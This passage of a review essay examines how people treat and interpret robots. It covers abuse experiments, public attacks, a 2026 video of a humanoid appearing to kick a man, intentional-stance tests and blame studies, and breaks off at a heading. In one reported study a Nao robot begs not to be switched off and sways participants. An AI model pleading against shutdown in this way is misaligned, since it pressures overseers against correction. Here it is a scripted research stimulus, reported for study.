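These results compare a humanoid with a human, so they can't show whether the humanoid's shape mattered. People might have objected just as strongly if the group had attacked a robot on wheels. Each participant also saw only one victim, so nobody had to say whether hitting a robot is as bad as hitting a man.

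People can feel for robots that look nothing like a person. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, summarise an experiment in which people watched someone torture Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot. The viewers expressed concern for Pleo and showed signs of physiological arousal.

Sympathy may also stop rising as robots become more lifelike. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* suggests that sympathy may fall for an android almost identical to a human, citing a finding that people perceived such an android as less empathetic than a more machine-like robot. But this finding seems to be about how much empathy the android appeared to have, not how much people felt for it, and people could still pity an android that seems cold.

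### Condemning abuse does not stop people joining in

Keijsers and colleagues tested whether people who object to mistreating robots also refrain from it. In their first experiment, held online, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or playing with its power supply. Some read that the robot could think and feel, and others that it only appeared to. The first group condemned the mistreatment slightly more, averaging 3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale.

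In a second experiment, 67 people read a similar introduction and then spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot with animated eyes. Those who had read that the robot had a mind again condemned mistreatment more (3.98 against 3.57, this time on a five-point scale). Before asking about mistreatment, the researchers had everyone choose one of four reviews to display next to Vector at an open day. Two were condescending, and one of these called Vector "just a silly little robot". The other two were about as positive and informative but more respectful.

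People who believed Vector had a mind were not significantly less likely to choose a condescending review. Surprisingly, those who chose one condemned mistreatment more than those who didn't.

This might mean that people can believe a robot deserves protection and still enjoy belittling it. The choice of review may instead have measured affection. One of the condescending reviews describes Vector as "not the brightest" but also adorable, and someone who had grown fond of the robot might well choose it. Keijsers and colleagues admit that they don't know whether anyone chose a review to humiliate Vector. With only 67 participants, they could also have missed a modest effect.

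The experiment is still a good reason not to use onlookers' answers to predict behaviour. It is less informative about the effect of a robot's body, because Vector looked the same to everyone and only the written introduction changed.

### Punishing a Nao on a screen and in a room

In another experiment, which Bartneck and Keijsers cite, participants showed pictures of faces to Nao, a small walking humanoid, and the robot guessed the emotion in each one. They responded to each guess by setting the robot's energy supply from 0 to 100. When they reduced the energy, the robot's lights dimmed and its speech slowed and slurred. The researchers measured punishment by the average energy level people set after a wrong answer.

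In the study, 143 people interacted online with an animated Nao, and 74 interacted with a physical Nao in a laboratory. The researchers assigned some participants to be "teachers", who decided which answers were right, and others to be "assistants", who had to accept the answers they were given. They also showed some participants a version of the introductory video with an extra 20 seconds about robots taking jobs and famous people's warnings about AI.

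People tended to treat the physical robot more mildly, as the protection hypothesis would suggest if physical presence strengthens sympathy. But physical presence had no simple main effect. The difference depended on the participant's role and on the video, and teachers who had seen the warning did not show this tendency.

The two groups also differed in more than whether the robot was present. The researchers recruited the online group through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the laboratory group mostly around a university campus. The online participants were about 40 on average, against about 28 for the laboratory participants who gave their age. People who have travelled to a laboratory and met the experimenter may also behave more politely than people doing a task at home. Any of these differences could have produced some of the mildness. Both groups dealt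 with a Nao, so the comparison is about the robot's presence and can't show whether its human shape mattered.

After the task, participants rated the robot's ability to think and feel. Among assistants who had not seen the warning, those who attributed more mind to the robot were kinder to it. The difference between the lowest and highest possible ratings corresponded to about 40 more points of energy. Among assistants who had seen the warning, those who attributed more mind to the robot were less kind to it, and the same difference in ratings corresponded to about 28 fewer points.

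The researchers' explanation is that people find robots threatening because robots are clever. People sympathise more easily with a harmless robot if it has a mind, but a rival with a mind is more dangerous. If this is right, human-like features could protect a robot in a toy shop and endanger it in a warehouse where people fear for their jobs.

The researchers could not say that a feeling of threat caused the reversal, because people who saw the warning did not report feeling more threatened than the others. They also measured mind attribution only after the punishment was over and did not manipulate it, so some participants may have cut the robot's power first and then decided that it couldn't feel much. Among the teachers who saw the warning, mind attribution made practically no difference.

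### A robot's body and its apparent mind

*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) had already tried to separate the effect of a robot's human-likeness on aggression from the effect of how much mind people see in it. Participants talked to a virtual robot that was either more or less human-like, and the researchers counted their aggressive replies. The researchers also primed some participants to feel powerful, because people who feel powerful tend to see less mind in other people.

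Participants who attributed less mind to the robot gave more aggressive replies, but the robot's human-likeness did not by itself predict aggression. This counts against a simple version of either hypothesis, in which adding human features to a robot reliably makes people kinder or crueller to it.

Priming participants to feel powerful did not make them see less mind in the robot, although it has that effect between people. These participants abused the less human-like robot significantly less than the more human-like one. This result fits the invitation hypothesis better than the protection hypothesis, but it comes from only one combination of conditions in an experiment with a robot on a screen.

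It is also unclear whether people treat a robot more harshly because they think it has less of a mind. Psychologists who study aggression between people have found that aggressors often play down their victim's ability to think and feel, which lets them keep a good opinion of themselves. If people do the same with robots, those who abuse a robot may rate its mind lower afterwards to excuse what they did.

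In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that people attributed a greater capacity for pain to a robot when someone harmed it than when nobody did. They also found effects in the opposite direction. A questionnaire given after an attack may therefore partly measure the attack's effect on the person answering.

### When human-likeness seems to invite abuse

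Some of the evidence that human-likeness invites abuse comes from a system with no body. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *What's to bullying a bot?*, analysed 283 conversations between users and Cleverbot, a text chatbot. Users were more verbally aggressive and made more sexual comments when Cleverbot's behaviour seemed more human-like.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from the protection hypothesis, but the researchers did not control how human-like Cleverbot was, and they warn against inferring cause and effect. An insult might draw a livelier, more human-sounding reply. A user enjoying a convincing conversation might also stay longer and have more time to become offensive.

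The study shows that people can be abusive even toward a machine without a body. A humanoid that chats may get the same insults as a chatbot, and it may also be kicked. The conversations in the study can't show whether having a body makes the insults more or less frequent.

The clearest case of physical abuse involves Robovie, a humanoid robot that moved around a Japanese shopping mall. Children insulted it, repeatedly blocked its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, Nomura and his colleagues interviewed children whose abuse was serious and obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine.

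Most of the children said they were curious about how Robovie would react or enjoyed abusing it. Most also thought of it as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. Keijsers and colleagues note in *Pay Them No Mind* that neither belief stopped the children from abusing the robot.

That is a serious problem for the protection hypothesis, at least as it applies to young children. A child who wants a reaction has good reason to pick a target that seems able to react, so the features that make adults pity a robot could make it more fun for children to torment.

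However, the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. The children who left Robovie alone may have been even more likely to see it as human-like. If 70 per cent of abusers and 90 per cent of the other children had called it human-like, most abusers would still have done so, but children who saw it that way would have been less likely to abuse it. The mall also had no machine-like robot for comparison.

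### Obeying an order to hurt a robot

Other experimenters have told people to harm a robot to see whether they would obey. The best-known version copies the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the 1960s. Milgram told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. Participants did not know that the shocks were fake and the other person was an actor.

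In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) replaced the actor with a robot that could move its face and shake its arms. They told 20 students and employees of a Dutch technical university to teach it word combinations and to raise the voltage by 15 volts after every shock. As the shocks grew stronger, the robot moved more violently and begged the participants to stop, with lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

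All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers had copied, where the victim was in the same room, the average final shock was 315 volts and 40 per cent of participants reached the maximum. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing other people.

Few would dispute that conclusion, but the comparison is a poor measure of the size of the difference. The researchers ran only the robot condition and took the human figures from Milgram's records. The two groups lived in different countries about four decades apart, and the later group could have heard of Milgram's famous experiment. Bartneck and Hu (2008) also acknowledge a possible ceiling effect in a fuller report, *Exploring the abuse of robots*. Since everyone in the robot condition reached 450 volts,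 nobody can tell how much further they would have gone.

The experiment also doesn't show what effect a human-like body has, because it included no machine-like robot for comparison. Bartneck and colleagues called that comparison an interesting next step. Another result suggests that human appearance may not restrain people much when they know that no real person will suffer. In a virtual-reality version by Slater and colleagues, summarised by Bartneck and Hu, 17 of 20 people gave the maximum shock to a virtual human.

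Bartneck and Hu then told 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. The robots were cheap toys that moved towards light, and the researchers had adjusted some of them to do so badly. Students hit these "stupid" robots about three times as often as the "smart" ones. Seeming intelligent may therefore have protected the smart robots, even though they looked nothing like humans.

The number of blows is a questionable measure of cruelty because it did not correlate with the number of pieces the robot broke into, and one strong blow can do more damage than several light taps. Bartneck and Hu suggest that some students who thought their robot was alive may have hit it hard once to spare it suffering. They also had few participants in each condition and describe their results as more an indication than solid proof.

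Researchers often treat hesitation before hitting a robot as a sign of empathy. To check this, Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people what they had been thinking when told to hit one. Participants first spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Pepper, discussing a shopping list and watching it mime playing the saxophone. The experimenter then handed them a metal mallet and told them to hit the robot hard on the head, once, but stopped them when they stood up to do it.

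Of the 65 people in the analysis, 62 got up to hit Pepper. But 37 said they had not wanted to and had obeyed because they thought hitting it was essential to the experiment. One participant said they would have refused if Pepper had been the experimenter's own robot at home. Compliance in these studies therefore partly reflects trust in scientists.

The interviews partly support the protection hypothesis. Sixteen people felt some connection to Pepper, and a few compared hitting it to hitting a child or a puppy. Some mentioned its big eyes and small size, but nine of the sixteen mentioned the shopping-list conversation, which they could also have had with a smart speaker.

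Many people hesitated for reasons unrelated to sympathy. Twenty-five were thinking about the robot's cost, and 18 were surprised by the mallet or its weight. Thirteen worried about how Pepper would react, for example by screaming or hitting back. Seven were working out how to do the most damage. An experimenter who measured only how long people hesitated might mistake all of this for empathy.

### Switching off a robot that objects

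Switching off a robot does no damage, so experimenters can leave the choice to participants. Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people plan a week and play a question game with a Nao robot, then told them they could switch it off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot begged not to be switched off and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who tried to switch it off waited an average of 10 seconds after an objection and about 4.7 seconds without one.

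The robot's objection changed what people did, though most still switched it off. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were surprised, curious about what would happen next, or afraid of doing something wrong.

The robot's earlier manner had a less predictable effect. It had joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. The friendly manner did not make people significantly more likely to leave the robot on. When the robot objected, people hesitated longest if it had previously been machine-like, about 14 seconds compared with 6 after a friendly conversation. Horstmann and colleagues think the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. If they are right, people hesitated because they were puzzled, which again makes hesitation a poor measure of sympathy.

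Other experiments suggest that a robot's behaviour can restrain people. Keijsers and colleagues describe a study in which Briggs and Scheutz had a Nao robot build a tower, then told participants to make it knock the tower down. People were less likely to insist when the robot protested emotionally. In an earlier experiment by Bartneck and his co-workers, people hesitated about three times as long before switching off an iCat, a robot modelled on a cat, if it had been both intelligent and agreeable during a game.

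Wieringa found something similar with rougher treatment, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. She let participants choose between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds.

In all these experiments, the robot's words, sounds or manner changed while its body stayed the same. The results are good evidence that a machine can gain some protection by seeming to mind what people do to it, but they can't show that it needs a human-like body to do so. A smart speaker that begged its owner not to unplug it might work just as well, or a human-like body might make the plea much more convincing. An experimenter could test this by giving a smart speaker and a human-like robot the same words and the same off switch.

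### hitchBOT and a robot without arms

Attacks in public are closer to what owners worry about, but the motives behind them are hard to infer. hitchBOT was a robot about three feet tall, with a head, a bucket for a body and pool noodles for arms. In 2015 it set out to hitchhike across the United States. Two weeks and 300 miles later, people found it in Philadelphia with its head cut off and its arms torn away.

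What happened to hitchBOT is consistent with either hypothesis. The strangers who gave it lifts may have warmed to its vaguely human figure, and whoever destroyed it may have enjoyed attacking something with a head and arms. But the head and arms also stuck out, so a vandal who didn't care that it looked human might have broken them off first. Nobody knows how a plain box would have fared on the same streets.

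The invitation hypothesis has a harder time explaining attacks on the Knightscope K5, a rounded security robot on wheels with no arms or legs. In 2017 a drunk man attacked one in a car park in Mountain View, California, causing only minor scratches. Popular Science lists many other attacks on machines with little or no human shape. People in San Francisco knocked over a Knightscope robot that an animal shelter had deployed to monitor homeless people, and smeared it with faeces. Others have kicked over delivery robots, slashed the tyres of driverless cars and destroyed one car by setting it on fire.

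A robot clearly doesn't need a human-like body to provoke an attack. The San Francisco robot's job seems to explain the hostility toward it better than its appearance does, and driverless cars may remind people of lost work. A humanoid doing the same jobs could meet the same hostility, though its shape might increase or reduce it.

The K5 does not fit the protection hypothesis neatly either. A local who heard about the Mountain View attack called it pathetic because the robot had no arms and the fight was unfair. The local applied a rule about fights between people to a machine that looks nothing like a person, and sympathised with it because it lacked a human feature.

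We can't tell from these incidents which kind of robot people attack more often, because news reports cover the attacks and not the thousands of hours when nobody touched the robot. A security company could get better evidence by sending a humanoid and a wheeled robot on the same patrol on alternate nights and counting the attacks per passerby. It would also have to count the people who stepped in to stop an attack, since a humanoid might attract both more attackers and more defenders.

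## When people read intention into a robot's movements

In a video that spread online in early September 2026, a man in a Russian electronics shop pushes a humanoid robot. Seconds later, the robot swings a leg towards him, as if to kick him. Some viewers read a motive into the movement. Ameesha S (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, quotes one who wrote that the robot "has its pride too" and another who thought it had tried to stay calm before giving in to its anger. A third believed someone was controlling it remotely.

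Many of these comments were jokes, so they are weak evidence of what people believed. But they show how readily people describe a single leg movement as a sign of temper.

### Four explanations for the kick

The video doesn't show why the leg moved. The robot may have been recovering its balance. A two-legged robot falls over unless its software keeps adjusting its joints, and after a shove the software may have to move a leg quickly, which it can do without any information about who pushed the robot. The robot may also have been partway through a stored routine, such as a dance, that included a kick, or an employee may have triggered the kick by remote control. Or the software may have detected the push and selected a kick in response, though even this would not require anger, since a programmer could write a rule that any push triggers a kick.

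| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Balance recovery | The robot's sensors recorded a sharp tilt just before the leg moved, and the same model moves the same way when someone pushes it with a long pole |
| Stored routine | The movement matches a file on the robot, which has also performed it without a push |
| Teleoperation | The robot's log contains a command from a controller at that moment |
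| Chosen response | The program has a step that detects a push and selects a kick, and the leg goes towards the person wherever they stand |

The direction of the leg's swing is weaker evidence of intention than it seems. If the push tipped the robot backwards, the leg could have flown forward as a counterweight, as a person's does when they slip on ice, although one would also expect the robot to step back, away from the man.

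According to the video's description, the robot kept moving afterwards, and someone eventually powered it down because it had become difficult to control. This would fit balance software that had failed to settle after the push. The description also suggests that someone was trying to control the robot, which makes teleoperation more plausible. More than one explanation could be true, because an operator could have started a stored kick just as the robot was losing its balance. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the robot's logs or an engineer's account.

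### What people mean by "it wanted to kick him"

The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who takes this stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on knowing what a thing was built to do. A driver who expects the brake to slow the car is taking the design stance.

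The intentional stance can be useful even when the thing has no mind. In Dennett's example, a chess computer's program is too complicated for an opponent to follow step by step, so the opponent can predict its moves better by asking which move would be best for a player who wanted to win.

Someone who says the robot wanted to kick the man could mean different things. They may be using "wanted" as shorthand, like a person who asks a phone why it is so stupid. They may believe the robot really had a goal. Or they may hold it morally responsible, which goes further, since one can believe a dog wanted a sausage without blaming it for taking one.

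Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, use Donald Duck to illustrate the difference between mentioning a mental state as shorthand and believing it is real. An audience understands that Donald is angry with the chipmunks who are stealing his pancakes without having to believe that he exists. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have aimed to find out whether people believe the robot's mental states are real. Most of the evidence therefore shows which explanations people choose, but not how literally they mean them.

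A survey about AI in general suggests that many people don't mean it very literally when they describe a robot as having intentions. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the average was 16 per cent because a minority thought it much more likely. The survey had no questions about robots, however, and a person could think that a robot has goals but feels nothing.

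### Measuring the stance with photographs of iCub

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced the InStance test, which measures how people explain the behaviour of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each of the test's 34 items shows three photographs of iCub in a scene, such as grasping an object or looking at a person, with two sentences below them. One sentence explains the scene mechanically, and the other refers to the robot's mental states. People move a slider towards the sentence they find more plausible. The slider runs from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental) and starts at 50.

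*I Am Looking for Your Mind* (Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two sentences that describe the same picture of the robot iCub. The mental sentence is "iCub pretends to be gardener", and the mechanical sentence is "iCub adjusts the force to the weight of the object". A person who prefers the mental sentence has credited iCub with imagination, or at least found that sentence a more natural description of the picture.

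In the 2019 study, 106 Italian speakers scored iCub at 40.7 on average, so they leaned towards mechanical explanations. Among the 89 who were unfamiliar with robots, 27 leaned towards intentional ones. Average scores for individual items ranged from 10 to 78.

The researchers showed that the overall average was well above zero, but it would be about 50 even if people had moved the slider at random. The spread between items is better evidence that people were choosing mental explanations for some scenes, because random answers would give every item a similar score.

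The wording of the sentences may have affected the results. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated draft sentences on a scale from 0 (mechanical) to 10 (mental). Sentences meant to sound mental averaged 8.2, but those meant to sound mechanical averaged 4.3, near the middle of the scale. The researchers rewrote 15 pairs of sentences and acknowledge that the wording needs further study.

InStance also can't show whether iCub's human shape matters, because participants judged only iCub. The researchers say a comparison is difficult because many of the mental sentences refer to things like where iCub is looking, and these make no sense for a robot without eyes. When they tried a version with a human actor, participants found it strange to read mechanical explanations of a person's behaviour.

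The test is more informative about context. For *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) gave the items to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 items that worked best together. iCub averaged 50.8 in scenes where it interacted with a person and 30.6 in scenes where it was alone. The item scores from 2019 show a similar gap, averaging about 50 for the 13 scenes that include a person and 35 for the other 21. Marchesi and her colleagues had reported no difference between the two kinds of scene, but they had examined how the items' scores correlated, not how high they were.

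A gap of 15 to 20 points is large, given that the robot's body stayed the same. The presence of a person may not fully explain the gap, because the scenes also differ in what iCub is doing and in the sentences offered.

The 2021 iCub study, *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, tested whether the way a robot moves affects people's InStance scores. Participants watched a real iCub that seemed to be playing solitaire on a laptop. In one session its head and eyes reproduced a person's varied movements, and in the other they repeated a single pattern. Average scores afterwards were almost identical, at 43.4 for the human-like movements and 43.8 for the repetitive ones. However, the 21 people who clearly leaned towards one kind of explanation did shift their choices in the direction of the behaviour they had just seen. The researchers suspect that the first session may have carried over into the second,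 since everyone saw both versions.

These scores are close to the 40.7 from people who had only seen photographs online. *In natural interaction with embodied robots* reports another experiment with a live iCub, which produced scores of 40.4 and 37.9 for two identities given to the robot. Meeting iCub in person doesn't seem to raise the score much, though the studies recruited different people and all used the same photographs for the test.

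### When Ellis burns the cake

Thellman and his co-authors compared how people explain a humanoid's behaviour with how they explain a person's. They gave 90 students pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person in the pictures given to 47 students and a humanoid robot in those given to the other 43. The students rated how intentional each of eight behaviours was on a seven-point scale, and how plausible various causes were.

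The average rating for intention was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Of the 58 comparisons of how plausible a cause was, 46 showed no significant difference. The students thought Ellis had somewhat less control over its behaviour as a robot (4.08) than as a person (4.61).

The matching averages are weaker evidence than they seem that people see humanoids as having intentions. The researchers' captions described Ellis as happy, frustrated or lying about having cooked dinner, which prompted any student who accepted them to take the intentional stance. The study also didn't include a wheeled or box-shaped version of Ellis, whose behaviour the students might have explained in the same way.

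The paper's results for bad behaviour are the most relevant to the Russian shop, but the paper reports them inconsistently. According to the results section, students rated three of the four bad behaviours as less intentional when the robot did them than when the person did. According to the discussion, they rated them as more intentional. The discussion is probably right, because the reported averages imply an intentionality score of about 3.3 for the robot's bad behaviour and 2.9 for the person's. Students also thought a goal was a more plausible cause when the robot burned the cake than when the person did (2.3 against 1.4).

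Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoids as more malevolent than humans. A more mundane explanation is that the students were unsure what a robot could intend. They rated the robot's good behaviour as less intentional than the person's (5.0 against 5.4), so its scores were closer to the middle of the scale for both good and bad behaviour. Most people know that humans don't usually burn cakes on purpose. They have less experience with robots, so they might be less willing to assume that a robot's mistake was an accident, even if they don't think the robot is malicious.

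### Suspicious generosity

People can also suspect a robot of hidden motives when it is too kind. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, studied "phantom costs", the drawbacks and ulterior motives that people imagine behind an offer that seems too good. For example, a stranger who gives away a parking space seems helpful, but if he also offers $10 to anyone who takes it, people start to wonder what is wrong with the space.

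The researchers had 664 Americans read a short story about such an offer, with a picture of the robot or person making it. The person was Hiroshi Ishiguro, and the five robots ranged from Jibo, which has almost no human features, through Sanbot, Nao and Romeo to Geminoid, the android copy of Ishiguro. Half the participants read about a free space and half about a free space plus $10. Participants then explained the offer in their own words and rated their suspicions on a seven-point scale.

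The extra $10 raised average suspicion from 3.1 to 4.55 and made people more likely to explain a robot's offer by what the robot wanted or believed. People gave far more such explanations for the human than for the robots, but not significantly more for any one robot than for another. Lebrun and colleagues had expected the robots to differ, with people treating generosity from a machine-like robot as an error, as they would if a vending machine dispensed too many snacks.

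Suspicion was higher only for the two that looked most human, averaging 4.79 for Ishiguro and 4.08 for Geminoid. The other four robots did not differ significantly from one another. Romeo, which has a head, arms and legs, did not arouse significantly more suspicion than Jibo. The paper's discussion says that the $10 offer made people especially suspicious of Geminoid and Ishiguro, but that interaction was not statistically significant. People were warier of those two regardless of the offer. Geminoid's picture is practically a picture of a man, and some people may be wary of a strange man who calls out to them in an unfamiliar street.

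The researchers predicted that people who anthropomorphised the agent more would be more suspicious, but they found the reverse. Their questionnaire combines several judgements, and not all of them fit this overall result. People who found the agent likeable or intelligent were less suspicious, while those who found it creepy or alive were more suspicious. Participants answered these questions after reading the offer, so a suspicious offer may also have made the robot seem less likeable.

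### Looks or behaviour

The studies suggest that whether people see intention in a robot depends more on what it does, and in what situation, than on how human it looks. In the parking experiment, $10 changed people's explanations, but switching the robot's body from Jibo to Romeo did not. In the InStance test, scores ranged from 10 to 78 even though the robot's body stayed the same. The solitaire experiment suggests that small details of movement matter less than the situation.

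This conclusion is tentative because most of the evidence comes from photographs and written stories, where a robot's appearance has less chance to matter than it would if people met a full-size robot in a shop. Every robot in the parking experiment also spoke fluent English and pointed out the space, and this human-like behaviour may have hidden any effect of the body.

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), a systematic review of 155 studies, found that both appearance and behaviour affect how readily people attribute mental states to robots. People generally attribute fewer mental states to computers than to robots, and fewer to robots than to humans, but this order seems to depend on whether the machine behaves socially. The difference between computers and robots is the best sign that having a body leads people to attribute more mental states. It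 doesn't isolate the effect of a human-like body, because many robots are not humanoid and robots differ from computers in more than shape.

*Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study that compared people's brain responses to a human, a robot and a computer program. Only the human partner activated the areas associated with reasoning about other minds. People may therefore use the same words for a robot's behaviour and a person's without thinking about the two in the same way.

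### A robot that objects to the closet

Some people do say that a robot has a mind when an interviewer asks them directly. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, the humanoid that children had abused in a Japanese mall. Robovie showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but she put it in anyway.

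In the interviews that followed, 79 per cent of the children said Robovie was intelligent and 60 per cent said it had feelings. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical, and 43 per cent of them thought it had feelings. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was alive, 38 per cent would not say yes or no, and some described it as in between.

| | Not all right to put it in the closet |
|---|---|
| A person | 98% |
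| Robovie | 54% |
| A broom | 0% |

The children treated Robovie as a person in some respects but not in others. Although 88 per cent agreed with its complaint about the game, only 14 per cent said people could not own it.

The comparison with a broom can't show that Robovie's head and arms caused this concern, because a broom differs from Robovie in nearly every way. Robovie had also talked about its interests, apologised for a mistake and pleaded with the experimenter, and this behaviour may have mattered more.

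A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout. Near the end of the interview, the researchers told each child that another child believed a person at a computer was controlling the robot. Eighty-one per cent said the other child was wrong. So when Robovie responded sensibly to what these children said, they credited the robot with judgement that was partly the operator's.

### Language models and hidden operators

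Human operators matter less to this kind of illusion now that a language model can hold the conversation. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people talk to IVO, a two-armed mobile robot that could take a package from them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the robot's replies for half the participants, and a person typed them for the rest. Both versions used the same synthetic voice, and the researchers delayed the model's replies to imitate human typing.

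After each of four interactions, participants said whether they had been dealing with a human or an AI. They were right 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They usually answered "AI", both with the language model (53 of 68 interactions) and with a human operator (50 of 68). Most people apparently assumed that a robot's words came from a machine and found little in the conversation to change their minds.

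The children in Robovie's laboratory made the same assumption with more confidence. Some readers of the parking story, by contrast, suspected a person behind the robot, and the more they suspected the robot of bad motives, the more they suspected that person too. In such cases, what seems to be a judgement about the robot may be about its operator. A viewer who thought that a shop employee had made the humanoid kick would be right to see an intention if the employee had one. The viewer would only have to decide whose intention it was.

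Hriscu and colleagues did not run the conversations without a robot, so their results can't show whether IVO's body made people more or less likely to think of a human. The researchers also asked who was producing the words, not whether the robot had its own goals.

### Blame

The children in the closet study judged whether someone could wrong a robot. In another experiment published in 2012, Kahn's group studied whether people blame a robot for wronging them. Robovie misjudged how 40 undergraduates had done in a game, which cost each of them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held it morally accountable to some degree. They thought it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

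Comparing Robovie with a vending machine is more useful than comparing it with a broom, because both machines can wrongly deprive someone of money. But a vending machine doesn't chat with its customers first or insist that it is right, so the way Robovie talks could explain the extra blame just as well as its body could.

Bertram Malle and his colleagues found more direct evidence that appearance matters. They asked people to judge a human or a robot in a dilemma where doing nothing lets several people die and acting kills one person to save them. In experiments published in 2015, people expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one person, and blamed it more than the human if it did not. A 2016 follow-up varied the picture of the robot. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for acting, and a human more for acting. When the picture showed a humanoid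 robot, this difference between robot and human disappeared.

So a human-like body can change which choice people blame a robot for, which is different from making them blame it more overall. The participants were also judging a fictional dilemma from a drawing, whereas a case like a robot kicking a customer in a shop involves no dilemma.

Blaming the robot also creates a practical problem, because it can't compensate a person whose shin it breaks. If the leg moved because of badly tuned balance software, a customer who says the robot lost its temper overlooks the people who could fix the software.

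### Does the human shape cause it?

The claim that a human-like body makes people see intention combines several smaller claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. People explain what humanoids do by beliefs and desires.
2. They do this more for a humanoid than for a differently shaped machine that does the same thing.
3. The shape itself makes the difference.
4. People mean these explanations as more than shorthand.

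People almost certainly explain a humanoid's behaviour by its beliefs and desires some of the time. They do so less often than the comments on viral videos might suggest, since people lean towards mechanical explanations of the humanoid iCub's behaviour when a test offers them.

The evidence that people read more intention into humanoids than into other robots is much weaker. The parking experiment is the closest to a fair test because all five robots made the same offers in the same words. It found no significant difference between the robots in the mental explanations people gave, but with roughly 55 people for each combination of robot and offer, it could have missed a modest difference. The review's finding that people attribute more mental states to robots than to computers gives the idea some support, but it doesn't isolate the effect of body shape.

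The closet interviews suggest that many children mean it when they say a robot has intentions, at least soon after the experience. Adults seem more doubtful. But even a belief that people only half hold might affect how they act. For example, among people who had seen a warning about AI, those who thought Nao had a mind punished it more.

One objection to this claim is that people see intentions in things that have no human shape, so a robot hardly needs a human-like body to seem angry. In the 1940s, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people describe moving triangles and circles as if they were characters with aims. People also ask a phone why it is stupid, or talk about what a chatbot wants or is trying to do.

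The triangles show that people can read intention into movement without a human shape, though a human shape may still have an effect. Timing could also be responsible. The triangles seemed to respond to one another's movements, and the robot's leg moved seconds after the man's push. That timing might have been enough to suggest retaliation in a machine of any shape.

A human-like body could still affect which intention people see. A leg swinging at someone looks like a kick because people know what kicks are and why people kick each other. If a wheeled robot had rolled into the man seconds after he pushed it, some viewers would no doubt have called it revenge, but more might have suspected a faulty brake. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. A researcher could do it fairly cheaply by animating the same push and delayed response with different machines, then asking viewers what happened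 before offering any explanations to choose from.

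## How dangerous people think a human-shaped robot is

A viewer who thinks the humanoid in the Russian shop kicked a man in anger will probably also think it is dangerous. But people can fear a robot without thinking it has intentions. A parent might worry that a robot will fall on a toddler, film the family in the bathroom, or do the parent's job for less money.

These are different harms, and a human-like body need not affect people's fear of each in the same way.

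| Kind of risk | Example | Can a disembodied system cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | A robot falls on a child | Only indirectly, for example through bad medical advice |
| Loss of privacy or money | A robot films someone undressing, or recommends a bad investment | Yes |
| Loss of jobs | A hotel replaces its porters | Yes, if the work needs no hands |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | People feel that being human is no longer special | Yes, by matching human abilities |

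Eeriness is not in the table because it is a feeling, while perceived risk is a judgement of how likely and how bad a harm would be. Eeriness may still affect perceived risk, since people often take a bad feeling about something as a sign that it is risky (the affect heuristic).

A redesign could lower one kind of perceived risk and raise another. If a manufacturer covered a metal humanoid in thick, soft skin and gave it a lifelike face, people might worry less about bumping into it but more that it could pass for a person. If a researcher asked them only how dangerous the robot seemed, these opposite shifts could cancel out, and the redesign would seem to have had no effect.

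### A financial adviser called David

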